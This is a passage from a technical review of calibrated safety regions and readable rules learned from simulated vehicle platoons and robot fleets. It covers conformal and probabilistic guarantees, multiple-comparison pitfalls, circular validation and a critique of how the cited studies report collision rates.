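Engineers may also want to calibrate several classifiers and keep the one that admits the most safe runs. Choosing this way multiplies the chance of a misleading result by the number of candidates. With nine candidates, keeping the total chance at one in a million takes about 1,200 runs instead of 1,030.

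### The conformal version

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk developed from the late 1990s, also uses a calibration set. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the same adjustable classifiers. Each possible label gets a score that is high when the label fits the case badly. For "unsafe" the score is the tipping point, and for "safe" it is the negative of the tipping point.

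Calibration computes the score of the true label for every run, safe or unsafe, and sets a cut-off so that a share 1 − ε of these scores are at or below it. With 1,000 runs and an ε of 10%, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. For a new case, the method keeps every label whose score is at or below the cut-off, which may be one label, both or neither. If it keeps both, the classifier cannot distinguish safe from unsafe at this level of risk. The conformal safety region consists of the cases for which the method keeps only the "safe" label.

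The labels that the method keeps include the true one with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that a new run is unsafe and inside the region, which is the quantity in the earlier theorem, is therefore at most ε. Unlike that theorem, the conformal guarantee has no δ. It averages over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, so the error rate for the set actually drawn can exceed ε. Nine runs are enough for a valid 10% guarantee, but about 13% of such calibrations would produce an error rate above 20%. With 1,000 runs, the error rate usually falls between 8% and 12%, but it still exceeds 10% in almost half of all calibrations. A manufacturer that calibrates once and sells thousands of machines would therefore want the guarantee with δ.

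The conformal version also assumes slightly less about the data. It requires exchangeable runs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, whereas the earlier theorem requires independent runs. The two regions can be close. At a risk level of 10%, the conformal region of Narteni and colleagues admitted 10% of the runs with collisions, and the probabilistic one admitted 7%.

### Three probabilities that share one symbol

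The two theorems limit the share of all runs that are both unsafe and inside the region. An operator is more likely to ask what share of the runs inside the region will end in a collision, and a safety assessor what share of the unsafe runs fall inside it. The table compares these three quantities for 1,000 invented runs, of which 250 are unsafe. The region contains 450 runs, 100 of them unsafe.

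| Probability | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and inside | 100 of all 1,000 runs | 10% |
| Unsafe, given that the run is inside | 100 of the 450 runs inside | 22% |
| Inside, given that the run is unsafe (the false-safe rate) | 100 of the 250 unsafe runs | 40% |

This region satisfies a 10% bound under the theorem, yet more than one in five of the runs it admits is unsafe.

The papers do not distinguish between these quantities. The proof in the 2023 paper establishes only the first row of the table, although the paper's wording is looser. Narteni and colleagues state the first row in their theorem but then describe their aim as limiting the false-safe rate. Toscano-Duran and colleagues want the guarantee in the second row and refer to the 2023 paper for the details, but its theorem does not support that stronger claim. At a risk level of 10%, their regions included about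 12% and 17% of the runs with collisions. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not limit that rate.

In the 2023 paper's test on simulated vehicle platoons, one region with a risk level of 10% contained 357 safe calibration runs and, if r was computed with the paper's formula, 51 unsafe ones. Those 51 runs were 5% of the calibration set but 12.5% of the runs in the region. The paper reports a collision rate of 16% for this region on test runs. The theorem makes a rate that high almost impossible as a share of all test runs, so the 16% may be a share of only the test runs inside the region.

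The theorem's bound means little when harm is rare. If only 2% of runs are unsafe, a region that admits every run already meets a 10% bound. Under the theorem, the region is the entire input space when the calibration set contains fewer than r unsafe runs. For a car that crashes once in a million trips, the boundary would exclude nothing unless ε were well below one in a million, and the formula would then require more than 100 million labelled trips.

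An engineer can also aim for the other two quantities, but this takes more runs. To keep the unsafe share of admitted runs below 10% in a region that holds 45% of runs, ε has to be 4.5%, which takes about 2,300 runs. A smaller ε also shrinks the region, so the engineer has to check its size again. To bound the false-safe rate, the engineer can apply the same counting argument to the unsafe runs alone. A 10% bound takes about 1,030 unsafe runs, or about 103,000 runs in total if one run in a hundred is unsafe.

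### What a test without errors shows

How much a test without errors shows about a boundary's safety depends on the number of unsafe cases in the test. If the true false-safe rate is p, the boundary classifies all n unsafe cases correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit on p of about 3/n. The condition in the theorem reduces to the same expression when r is 1. A hundred unsafe cases without an error therefore show only that the false-safe rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 unsafe cases without an error. Safe cases don't count towards n, so a test of 10,000 runs with only 100 unsafe cases gives the same 3% limit.

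The limit applies to a boundary that was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. Narteni's doctoral thesis, *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes earlier methods that search over the thresholds of readable rules to minimize the error on the class of interest. One of them is called "rules with zero error". Zero error on the data used in the search shows that the search succeeded, but the true error rate may be much higher.

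Suppose an analyst tries 50 unrelated boundaries, each with a true false-safe rate of 5%, on 60 unsafe cases. Each boundary has a less than 5% chance of making no errors, but there is a 91% chance that at least one makes none, and the analyst will report that boundary. This chance is lower when the boundaries resemble one another, but the reported error rate is still biased downward.

The analyst can correct for the number of candidates, as Carlevaro and colleagues do when they choose among classifiers. In the example, this correction raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 10.9%. A grid of 20 values for each of three thresholds contains 8,000 candidates, and with 1,000 unsafe cases the corrected limit is 1.2% instead of 0.3%. The correction works only if the analyst counts every boundary the search could have chosen, including those that use other quantities. A simpler option is to freeze the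 chosen boundary and test it once on fresh cases.

Tuning a single offset to zero error is an exception. If the analyst fixed the classifier beforehand and only shrinks its region until it contains no unsafe runs, the theorem with r = 1 already accounts for the choice of offset.

### Why the guarantee depends on the sampling

Carlevaro and colleagues point out that the calibration runs must come from the conditions for which the engineer wants the guarantee, but need not resemble the training data. In robotics, a team can therefore train a classifier on simulated runs and calibrate it on a smaller number of real ones. The guaranteed probability depends on how the runs are drawn as well as on the boundary.

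Toscano-Duran and colleagues sampled the robots' safety margin uniformly from 0 to 10 cm to study collisions, and from 0 to 50 cm to study deadlocks. If margins above 10 cm never lead to a collision, a boundary that admits unsafe runs 5% of the time in the narrower range would do so 1% of the time in the wider one, even though the robots and the boundary are the same.

Real operators do not choose settings at random, so a collision rate averaged over all runs may offer them little protection. An operator who wants the fleet to work fast, for example, may always stay near the edge of the permitted region. If all the admitted collisions lie in a strip near the edge that contains a tenth of the sampled runs, an overall rate of 5% means that half the runs in this strip end in a collision.

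Retraining a learned controller changes the runs it produces, so a calibration set collected before retraining no longer represents them. Using the envelope can have a similar effect, since a filter that alters a robot's movements changes the situations it meets and possibly how others respond to it.

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) adds a conformal filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. One network predicts where nearby agents will move. Calibration then puts a circle around each predicted position, sized so that all the true positions lie within their circles with a set probability. A second network follows the controller's plan as closely as it can while avoiding the circles. In simulation, the filter reduced one controller's collisions by 80%.

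The guarantee assumes that the robot's own actions do not change how the others move. Strawn and colleagues argue that this holds approximately and leave a thorough treatment to later work. The guarantee also covers only the circles. The second network learned to avoid them through penalties in training, so the robot may still enter one.

### Adjusting the boundary during operation

Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption that new data resemble old data. They watch their own errors and become more cautious after each one. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, build on a rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021:

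next error level = current error level + λ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 otherwise. A lower level makes the method leave a larger margin for error. In one experiment the target miss rate was 20% and the step size λ was 0.05, so each miss lowered the level by 0.04 and each success raised it by 0.01. The level can stay steady only if there are four successes for every miss, which matches the target. This holds for any sequence of data, even if conditions change.

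If the level starts at the target, the bound with these values guarantees that the average error rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so the guarantee provides hardly any protection early in a run.

Huriot and colleagues use a filter that can overrule a controller. A learned function predicts how safe the next state will be if the controller's command is carried out. After the step, the filter compares the prediction with a new estimate based on the latest camera image. If recent predictions have been too high, the filter raises the predicted safety value required for the controller to keep control. A learned backup takes over when the prediction is below the required value.

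They tested it on a simulated car that had to steer round two obstacles, and disturbed the car's speed and steering in ways that did not occur in training. In runs of about 600 steps, the car spent an average of 17.8 steps below the required safety value without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. In a harder simulated task with runs of 1,000 steps, the car had 19.9 unsafe steps with the most cautious adaptive setting and 140.1 with the fixed threshold. But it reached only 0.8 goals per run with that adaptive setting, compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter.

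Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft". It limits how often the learned safety estimate turns out worse than predicted, not how often the car crashes. An average error rate of 20% would be intolerable if each error were a collision. The method also needs frequent feedback. It gets this from prediction errors at every step, but a fleet cannot learn its limits from crashes in the same way. Nobody has shown that the learned backup is safe.

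They also describe two approaches from 2025. UNISafe, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, calibrates a limit on unfamiliarity before deployment and treats any state beyond it as a failure, which can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but harmless places. An earlier multi-robot method by Huriot and Sibai combines barrier functions with adaptive caution and limits how often, on average, other robots' movements fall outside the predicted bounds.

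These methods are poorly suited to an envelope that people are supposed to read. A reviewer can understand the update rule, but the threshold changes at every step, so there is no fixed number to approve. In the experiments, the threshold also applied to a value that a neural network computed from images, and nobody can check that value with a physical measurement.

### Carrying the guarantee over to readable rules

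Both fleet studies extracted their short rules from the curved regions with Anchors, a method that starts from a case near the boundary and looks for a simple condition under which the classifier nearly always gives similar cases the same label. The method measures agreement with the classifier only in one neighbourhood, so a rule that agrees well there may admit many unsafe cases elsewhere.

The four rules that Narteni and colleagues extracted admitted between 8.6% and 34% of the runs with collisions. Two of the rules were combined to admit any run with a safety margin above 0.07 m or a relaxation time of at most 0.25 s (a shorter relaxation time makes the robots react faster). This combined rule admitted 21% of the runs with collisions, while the curved regions admitted 7% and 10%.

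The bound on "unsafe and inside" carries over to the rule if every case that satisfies the rule is also inside the calibrated region, because the rule then cannot admit an unsafe case that the region excludes. A bound on the false-safe rate would carry over too, but a bound on the unsafe share of admitted cases would not, because the rule might select the most dangerous part of the region. One pair of rules from Toscano-Duran and colleagues admitted no test run that its region had rejected, and it admitted 9% of the runs with collisions, compared with 12% for the region. Another pair admitted 30% of the runs that its region had rejected, and it admitted 26% of the runs with collisions, compared with 17% for the region.

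Some researchers avoid the approximation by calibrating the rules themselves. This requires a score for how well a label fits a case according to the rules. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (2020) uses the quality of the best rule that predicts the label. A rule's quality is the share of covered examples that it gets right minus √(1/n), where n is the number of examples covered. A rule that is right for 94% of 10,000 examples therefore outranks one that is right for 95% of 100. *Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets* (2025) instead changes the training to penalise rules that support wrong labels, so that calibration leaves fewer cases undecided.

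Narteni proposes CONFIDERAI, a score for if-then rules that accounts for how far a case lies from the edges of the rules, how the rules overlap and how relevant each one is. Relevance is the rule's coverage multiplied by one minus its error, so a rule that covers 40% of the safe cases and admits 4% of the unsafe ones has a relevance of 0.38. Conformal calibration then picks out a "critical set", the cases for which the target class is the only label left. Narteni uses this set to relabel the data and learns new rules from the relabelled data. In tests on artificial data and real applications, the new rules performed better on the target class than the original ones.

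However, the error bound applies to the critical set. The new rules again approximate that set and can admit cases outside it, so they need their own calibration before the guarantee can apply to them.

The adjustable classifier allows a simpler way to do this, because the theorem does not require a curved boundary. Narteni and colleagues learned the rule "safety margin above 0.07 m and relaxation time at most 0.79 s" directly from their data. Neither fleet study tried this, but an engineer could tighten both thresholds by the same fraction of their ranges and use a calibration set to choose the fraction. With a fraction of one tenth, the rule would become "above 0.08 m and at most 0.69 s". The theorem would apply to that rule as written, and a technician could still read it. Coverage would be lower, because a box with straight sides must exclude more safe cases than a curved region to exclude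 the same unsafe ones.

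## Driving simulations: rules extracted from collision data

Researchers at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) were extracting readable safety regions from collision data on simulated car platoons about five years before Carlevaro and colleagues published their theorem for calibrating such regions. In *Identification of Safety Regions in Vehicle Platooning via Machine Learning*, Mongelli and Muselli (2018) varied the speed, the spacing and the share of lost radio messages, and used a program to search for combinations that never led to a collision. They reported an error "very close to zero" on test data. In *Performance validation of vehicle platooning through intelligible analytics*, Mongelli and Muselli (2019) tried several rule-learning programs on simulated platoons and reported the same. CNR presents the idea as an alternative to brute-force simulation, the main way engineers assess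 the safety of such systems.

Two later papers explain how to reduce the error towards zero and the trade-offs of doing so: *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) and a shorter journal version, *Sensitivity of Logic Learning Machine for reliability in safety-critical systems* (Narteni, Orani and colleagues, 2022).

### The simulated platoon

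The cars use cooperative adaptive cruise control, which sets each car's speed from its own sensors and from radio messages sent by other cars. The controller is a written control law. (A later section covers platoon controllers trained by reinforcement learning.) As Carlevaro and colleagues describe the model, each simulated car obeys two equations:

m × (rate of change of speed) = F − (a + bv²)

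rate of change of gap = speed of the car in front − own speed

Here m is the car's mass, v its speed and F the force the controller applies, while a and b describe rolling resistance and air drag. All the cars start at the same speed with equal gaps, and then the leader brakes. The simulator records a collision when any gap falls below 2 m, even if the cars don't touch.

Narteni and colleagues used 4,744 runs in which five quantities varied.

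| Quantity | Range | What determines it on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | 3 to 8 | The operator |
| Initial gap | 4 to 9 m | The operator |
| Initial speed | 10 to 90 km/h | The operator, within traffic |
| Packet error rate (share of messages lost) | 0.2 to 0.5 | Radio conditions |
| Leader's braking force | 1,000 to 8,000 N | Whatever happens ahead of the platoon |

Lost messages matter most when several go missing in a row, because news that the leader is braking then reaches the followers late. If losses are independent, a car misses five messages in a row about 1% of the time at a packet error rate of 0.4 and about 0.03% at 0.2.

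With standard settings, the rule-learning program classified 86% of the test runs correctly but labeled a quarter of the collisions as safe. The reported figures are consistent only if about 8% of the runs ended in a collision, in which case labeling every run as safe would have been 92% accurate.

### How the programs produce rules

The program was the Logic Learning Machine, which works in three steps:

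1. It cuts the range of each quantity into intervals and describes every run by a string of bits that marks the intervals its values fall in. If the cuts for speed are at 28.5 and 54.5 km/h, for example, each run gets three bits for speed.
2. A procedure called shadow clustering looks for bit patterns, known as implicants, that pick out groups of runs with the same outcome.
3. It translates each pattern back into conditions. A pattern that accepts the two lower speed intervals becomes "speed at most 54.5 km/h".

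The program uses the whole training set for every rule, so rules can overlap. By default, a rule may wrongly cover up to 5% of the runs with the other outcome. If engineers set this limit to zero, shadow clustering builds only groups that contain a single outcome.

The program also ranks conditions by relevance. It removes a condition from a rule, measures how much the rule's error rises, and multiplies that rise by the share of the target class that the full rule covers. Suppose a rule covers 30% of the safe runs and no collisions, but would cover 20% of the collisions if its speed limit were removed. The speed limit then has a relevance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the same speed also satisfies a condition with a relevance of 0.1 in a second rule, its combined relevance is 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 0.15. The interval with the highest combined relevance is most strongly tied to an outcome.

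Skope-rules, an open Python module, instead trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and turns every path through a tree, or part of a path, into a candidate rule. It then discards rules that are too imprecise or cover too little, along with near-duplicates that compare the same quantities in the same direction. With the minimum precision set to 1, it keeps a safety rule only if every run that meets the rule's conditions was safe.

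### Three ways to reach a false-safe rate of zero

One of Narteni and colleagues' methods, "reliability from outside", starts with the intervals most closely tied to collisions, here a packet error rate above 0.43 and a braking force of at least 7,500 N. It widens them until every recorded collision falls into at least one. The safety region is what remains, with a packet error rate below 0.415 and a braking force below 4,370 N. It contained no collisions and 34% of the safe runs.

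"Reliability from inside" starts from the two intervals most closely tied to safe runs, a packet error rate of at most 0.33 and a braking force below 3,500 N, and shrinks them until they contain no collisions. The resulting region admits runs with a packet error rate below 0.213 or a braking force below about 1,100 N, and it kept only 13% of the safe runs. This is largely because the conditions are joined by "or", so each has to exclude every collision by itself. If the two starting intervals had been joined by "and", they would have needed no shrinking, because their intersection lies entirely within the collision-free region from the outside method.

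The last method begins with rules that admit no collisions in the training data. The Logic Learning Machine found 99 such rules for the platoon, and Narteni and colleagues combined the four that covered the most safe runs. A run counts as safe if it satisfies any one of them:

- at most 5 vehicles and a speed of at most 54.5 km/h
- a packet error rate of at most 0.295, at most 7 vehicles and a speed of at most 86.5 km/h
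- a speed of at most 28.5 km/h and a packet error rate of at most 0.445
- a speed of at most 28.5 km/h, at most 6 vehicles and an initial gap of at most 7.86 m

They then adjusted the thresholds of the two most influential quantities, speed and packet error rate, to remove the remaining errors. They did the same with four rules from skope-rules. The table gives the results for the platoon and for a second data set, on fatigue in industrial work.

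| Region | Platoon: false-safe rate | Platoon: coverage | Fatigue: false-safe rate | Fatigue: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside, two quantities | 0% | 34% | 0% | 20% |
| From outside, three quantities | 0% | 19% | not tried | not tried |
| From inside, two quantities | 0% | 13% | 0% | 6% |
| Logic Learning Machine, zero-error rules | 5% | 55% | 6% | 75% |
| The same rules after adjustment | 2% | 45% | 2% (2021) or 0% (2022) | 42% |
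| Skope-rules, zero-error rules | 4% | 57% | 11% | 69% |
| The same rules after adjustment | 2% | 52% | 7% | 67% |

Before adjustment, the zero-error rules admitted between 4% and 11% of the unsafe cases, although they had made no errors on the training data. The drop in coverage from two quantities to three is more surprising, because adding a limit of eight vehicles to the two-quantity rule would exclude nothing. The best three-quantity region therefore cannot be smaller than the two-quantity region, so the search must have missed that solution or been unable to consider it.

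### Reading the platoon rules

Reading these rules can reveal problems that the error rates don't show. One of the four Logic Learning Machine rules sets an upper limit on the initial gap. For six cars at 25 km/h with a packet error rate of 0.48, the combined rule accepts gaps of 7 m and rejects gaps of 8.5 m, although more room should help. One of the skope-rules accepts only speeds above 64.5 km/h. Under the skope-rules set, eight cars with a packet error rate of 0.40 and a leader braking at 4,000 N are unsafe at 55 km/h and safe at 70 km/h. Either the simulated controller behaves this way, or the program found a small range of settings in which no collision happened to occur. More runs at those settings would show which explanation is correct.

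The outside region has a different weakness because it limits the leader's braking force. An operator can choose the speed and the number of cars, but not how hard the leader will have to brake when a lorry stops in front of it. Assuming the cars weigh 1,500 kg, 4,370 N gives a deceleration of 2.9 m/s², and the hardest braking in any run is 5.3 m/s². In the worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car can brake at 8 m/s². The four Logic Learning Machine rules do not use braking force, so an operator could apply them before departure, but they also come from runs that did not include a full emergency stop.

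The exact thresholds are also somewhat doubtful. Every braking-force limit in the learned rules falls halfway between consecutive multiples of 1,000 N, which suggests that the simulations used only those multiples. If so, no run tested a force between 4,000 and 5,000 N, and the 4,370 N limit is a guess.

Narteni and colleagues write that they adjusted the zero-error rules on a test set, so those runs are no longer an independent test. Neither paper describes a check on runs not used in the search, and both leave cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different splits of the data) to future work. A new test set of the same size would contain only about 110 collisions, so by the 3/n limit, a perfect result would show a false-safe rate below about 3%.

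### The fatigue data

The second data set was recorded from 15 people who wore motion sensors while performing a simulated industrial task for three hours. Every ten minutes they rated their own exertion, and a rating of 13 or more counted as fatigue. The outside method produced a "non-fatigue region" based on the rotation of the back and the variability of jerky wrist movements. The region contained no fatigued cases and 20% of the non-fatigued ones.

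The inside region was even smaller and harder to justify. It included anyone whose average chest acceleration was more than 3.65 standard deviations above the mean, which hardly anyone in the data can have met. Because such open-ended limits could admit movements that nobody performing the task would make, Narteni and colleagues cut the regions off at the lowest and highest values recorded for people up to 40 and for people over 40.

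Both papers attribute the differences between the two data sets more to noise than to the choice of algorithm. Noise would shrink a region with no errors. Suppose 100 rested workers are spread evenly along a scale and one tired worker is a fifth of the way up. A region that starts at the low end and stops short of the tired worker contains only 20 of the 100 rested workers. Self-reported fatigue should produce many such cases, since two people who move in the same way may rate themselves 12 and 13. A simulator measures every gap exactly, but because messages are lost at random, the same settings can still lead to a collision in one run and a safe stop in the next.

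But neither paper measures the noise, and the table does not fit the explanation very well. Before adjustment, the Logic Learning Machine rules covered more of the safe cases in the fatigue data than in the platoon data, with almost the same false-safe rate. Those rules combine many body measurements, whereas the boxes use only two, so some of the coverage may be lost because the boxes leave out the other measurements.

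The data set is also small. Eighteen ratings from each of 15 people make 270, and a test set of a third of those would contain about 50 fatigued cases, so a single case would change the false-safe rate by 2 percentage points. This may be why the 2021 paper reports a false-safe rate of 2% for the adjusted rules and the 2022 paper reports zero, with identical thresholds and coverage. If the test cases came from the same 15 people as the training cases, the result is also little evidence of how the rules would perform for other people.

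### Regions with a guarantee

Carlevaro (2021), in *Reliable AI Through SVDD and Rule Extraction*, looked for zero-error regions in the platoon data. The classifier transforms the data so that the boundary can curve, then encloses one class in the smallest possible sphere. In 2023, Carlevaro and colleagues used probabilistic safety regions, which replace the goal of zero observed errors with a stated risk level. From 20,000 simulated runs with packet error rates from 0 to 0.5, they used 3,000 for training and calibrated on 10,320 for a 1% risk level, 2,064 for 5% and 1,032 for 10%. They built 81 regions, one for each combination of three classifier types, nine settings per type and three risk levels.

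The size of the usable space depended heavily on the type of classifier. At the 1% level, the best region from logistic regression held 5,378 safe calibration runs, more than half of the calibration set. The best region from a support vector machine held 2,361, and the worst 825. Carlevaro and colleagues report that their regions are larger than those from earlier work that tuned the radius of a sphere on the same data.

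The reported collision rate for the test runs is above the chosen risk level in 28 of the 81 cases, and reaches 4% at the 1% level. As with the 16% rate in the previous section, this is probably because the reported rates count only the runs inside the region. An operator who took "1%" as the chance of a collision inside the region would have underestimated the risk in 15 of the 27 regions calibrated to that level.

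All 81 boundaries are curved surfaces that no short condition can describe. The platoon studies so far therefore offer either readable rules without a guarantee or guaranteed regions that people cannot read. Calibrating a rule's thresholds directly, as the previous section suggests, would avoid that choice, but none of these studies tried it.

### Falsified messages and misread signs

Vehicles in a platoon can also receive false messages. In *Design of countermeasure to packet falsification in vehicle platooning*, Mongelli (2021) used rankings of quantities and intervals to design a detector for falsified packets and a response to them. In simulated attacks, no collisions occurred under the conditions that the rules classified as safe. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary packet loss. Testing randomly drawn conditions estimates how often failures happen by chance,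 but an attacker who knows the rules can search for a single permitted setting in which an attack works.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) presents a method for handling false data while the cars are moving. An observer estimates how the platoon should be behaving and compares the estimate with the messages the cars exchange. When it detects an attack, the cars stop relying on messages and switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control, and a coordinator can then isolate the compromised vehicle. The paper compares the method with two other control schemes in simulation and also tests it on a team of scaled-down robot cars.

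*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* applies a runtime check called SafeML to a platoon in which a neural network reads speed-limit signs. SafeML compares the colours in each camera image with those in the training images of the sign the network reports. It marks the reading as unreliable if any of the three colour channels differs by more than chance would explain. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines this result with the speed, the gap and the quality of the sensors to estimate which of six states the platoon is in, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

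Without SafeML, the Bayesian network's most likely state was "fully safe", at 42%, even when a misread sign had led a car to exceed the real limit. When SafeML marked a reading as unreliable, the most likely state became "critical ML failure", at 54%, or 42% if the car was also exceeding the limit it had read. The platoon then falls back on ordinary adaptive cruise control. The paper tabulates eight cases in which SafeML marked the reading as unreliable, two of them false alarms on correctly read signs, and reports that SafeML sometimes misses a misreading. The percentages depend on how the network's designers filled it in, and the paper does not count collisions, so the results show that a warning changes the estimated state but not how many accidents it would prevent.

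### Labels that come from the rule itself

The platoon research has stayed mostly in simulation. The FORESEEN project (2026) again validated its platooning method by co-simulation, in which several simulators run together. According to CNR's project page, the project also plans a laboratory demonstration with off-the-shelf mobile robots.

Simulation is good at exposing bad rules and takes only computing time. If a collision occurs inside a region that a rule marks as collision-free, the rule is wrong, at least for the simulated platoon. A run without collisions is much weaker evidence that the rule is right. When a rule is learned and tested in the same simulator, the test only shows whether the rule describes that simulator. If the simulator underestimates how long radio messages are lost in a tunnel, the rule and its test contain the same mistake. The inputs that Narteni and colleagues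 varied also do not include wet roads, worn brakes or a car cutting into the platoon.

The extreme form of this problem is circular validation, in which the label is computed from the same quantity as the rule. For example, the rule "safe if the smallest gap stays above 2 m" would make no errors on the platoon data because it restates the definition of a collision. Narteni and colleagues' rules avoid this because they use settings chosen before the leader brakes.

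*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much circularity can inflate a result. It uses two driving datasets to compare methods for scoring how dangerous a car's path is. DeepAccident includes collision labels, but Bench2Drive does not, so Luo and colleagues labelled a Bench2Drive path as a collision if the three-dimensional boxes around two vehicles overlapped within four seconds. They measured how often each method gives a randomly chosen collision a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe path, where guessing would achieve 0.5. A learned method by Lu and colleagues, which takes time to collision as its input, scored 0.66 on DeepAccident and 0.99 on Bench2Drive. Luo and colleagues mark the higher figure as circular because time to collision also determines the label.

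The overlap test is not an accurate substitute for real collision labels. On DeepAccident, where both are available, the test scored only 0.65 against those labels. It can miss a brief contact because it checks the boxes at separate moments, and it found overlaps in 286 of the 6,630 paths that the data set lists as free of collisions. A method with a near-perfect score against the test can therefore still be poor at identifying collisions.

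Luo and colleagues propose their own score, FutureRisk, which can adjust a physical formula for the required safety time by at most a factor of two before a further bounded correction. It scored 0.79 on DeepAccident's own labels, the best of the methods they compared. Its 0.83 on Bench2Drive deserves less weight than they give it, because they trained FutureRisk towards a target computed with the same overlap test. This makes the figure partly circular too, though they do not mark it as such.

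In the same comparison, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety scored 0.53 on DeepAccident, barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its fixed envelope, which they say is too conservative and ignores the scene. But the comparison favours FutureRisk, which uses the complete four seconds, including what happened after each moment it scores. The fixed rule uses only the current speeds and gap, and is meant to determine when a car should brake. Many cars that follow too closely never crash, so a rule that correctly requires all of them to brake will still be poor at predicting which ones will crash.

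## Simulated robot fleets: rules found after the runs against rules set before them

Unlike the platoon studies, two studies of simulated robot fleets let readers compare learned rules with a calculated limit, because an engineer can work out a safe margin for the robots' navigation program before any run. In 2024, Narteni and colleagues learned rules from the program's settings. In 2025, Toscano-Duran and colleagues, a team that includes everyone from the 2024 study, learned rules from how the robots spread out as they moved.

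### Twenty robots at a crossing

Both teams used Navground, a simulator for testing navigation methods, and ran 10,000 simulations of 20 robots. They modelled the robots on the Thymio, a two-wheeled machine 8 cm in size. Half of the robots shuttled between two targets on one line, and the other half between two targets on a second line that crossed the first in the middle. In the 2024 study, the targets on each line were 4 m apart and the robots had perfect perception. Runs lasted five minutes in 2024 and 200 seconds in 2025. A run with even one collision counted as unsafe.

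The hand-written navigation program repeats three steps every 0.1 s:

1. It picks the direction in which the robot would get closest to its target before hitting anything. For this calculation it adds the safety margin σ to the robot's radius.
2. It chooses a desired speed of D/η, up to a maximum of 0.12 m/s. D is the free distance ahead and η is the time within which the robot should be able to stop.
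3. It changes the robot's velocity at a rate of (desired velocity − current velocity)/τ, where τ is the relaxation time. A short relaxation time makes the robot react quickly.

The robot starts to slow down when it has less than 12 cm of free space ahead if η is 1 s, or less than 3 cm if η is 0.25 s. All 20 robots in a run shared the same values of η, τ and σ. The teams drew η and τ at random between 0 and 1 s, and to study collisions they drew σ between 0 and 10 cm.

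### A margin of 33 cm or 7 cm

Narteni and colleagues give a formula for a margin that rules out collisions between these robots:

σ = 2v(Δt + τ + τ_rot)

Here v is the top speed of 0.12 m/s, Δt is the 0.1 s between commands, and τ_rot is an extra 0.5 s for turning. The terms can be read as stopping distances. With a relaxation time of 0.79 s, a robot travels 1.2 cm before its next command, 9.5 cm while it slows down, and another 6 cm because of the delay in turning. The total is 16.7 cm, which the factor of 2 doubles to a margin of about 33 cm to allow for another robot coming the other way. Narteni and colleagues call this margin very conservative, because the worst case it covers rarely if ever happens. However, it does not allow for sensing errors, so real robots would need more.

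For the same relaxation times, the simulation data produced a much smaller margin than the formula. One learned rule classifies a run as safe if the margin is above 7 cm and the relaxation time is at most 0.79 s. It covered 40% of the safe runs and had a false-safe rate of 4%. Narteni and colleagues present it as a less conservative estimate than the formula, and as an example of how learning can find cut-off values that even experts do not know exactly.

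The formula is meant to exclude every collision, while the learned rule lets some through. The study's accuracy figures imply that a little under half of all runs had a collision, and that about 8% of the runs the learned rule admitted had one.

The simulations also did not test the formula. It gives a margin of 14.4 cm for a relaxation time of zero and 38.4 cm for a relaxation time of 1 s, but the largest margin simulated was 10 cm, so none of the 10,000 runs satisfied the calculated rule. The runs show how often robots collide when the margin is well below the calculated one, but they cannot show that the formula works or that a smaller margin would be enough.

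Toscano-Duran and colleagues came closer to testing the calculated rule but did not report a test. To study deadlocks, which hardly ever occurred with margins up to 10 cm, they drew margins of up to 50 cm. About 47% of the settings in this wider range satisfy the formula. If the team ran 10,000 simulations there too, about 4,700 of them obeyed the rule, and counting the collisions in those runs would test it directly. If there were none, the 3/n limit would put the collision rate below about 0.06%.

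The reported accuracy figures imply that around 56% of the runs in the wider range had a deadlock. Small margins almost never caused one, so roughly 70% of the runs with margins above 10 cm must have deadlocked at some point. An operator who follows the formula may get a fleet that never collides but often fails to deliver anything.

### Reading the rules from the settings

Narteni and colleagues used two rule-learning programs, the Logic Learning Machine and skope-rules, and later extracted four single-condition rules from their safety regions. The table gives a selection, with all rates measured against the simulated outcomes.

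| A run counts as safe if | Coverage | False-safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| margin above 0.07 m and relaxation time at most 0.79 s | 40% | 4% |
| margin above 0.07 m and η above 0.37 s | 35% | 1.8% |
| margin above 0.03 m, η above 0.25 s and relaxation time at most 0.63 s | 51% | 1.8% |
| margin above 0.057 m and relaxation time above 0.59 s | 21% | 13% |
| margin above 0.07 m | 49% | 8.6% |
| relaxation time at most 0.25 s | 36% | 13% |
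| margin above 0.07 m or relaxation time at most 0.25 s | 70% | 21% |

The last rule, the combined one mentioned earlier, misses the 10% target of the safety regions. About one in five of the runs it admits had a collision, because joining two conditions with "or" lets in the mistakes of both. A robot with no safety margin passes if it reacts within a quarter of a second, and a slower one passes if its margin is 8 cm. Narteni and colleagues consider the rule a promising compromise between safety and transparency, given how hard it is to approximate a curved region with straight-sided boxes.

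The rule that requires a relaxation time above 0.59 s covers only robots that react slowly. Other rules in the same set cover quicker robots, so this rule does not mean that they are less safe. But a technician who copied only this rule onto a checklist would reject some of the safest settings, and the rule would still admit 13% of the runs with collisions.

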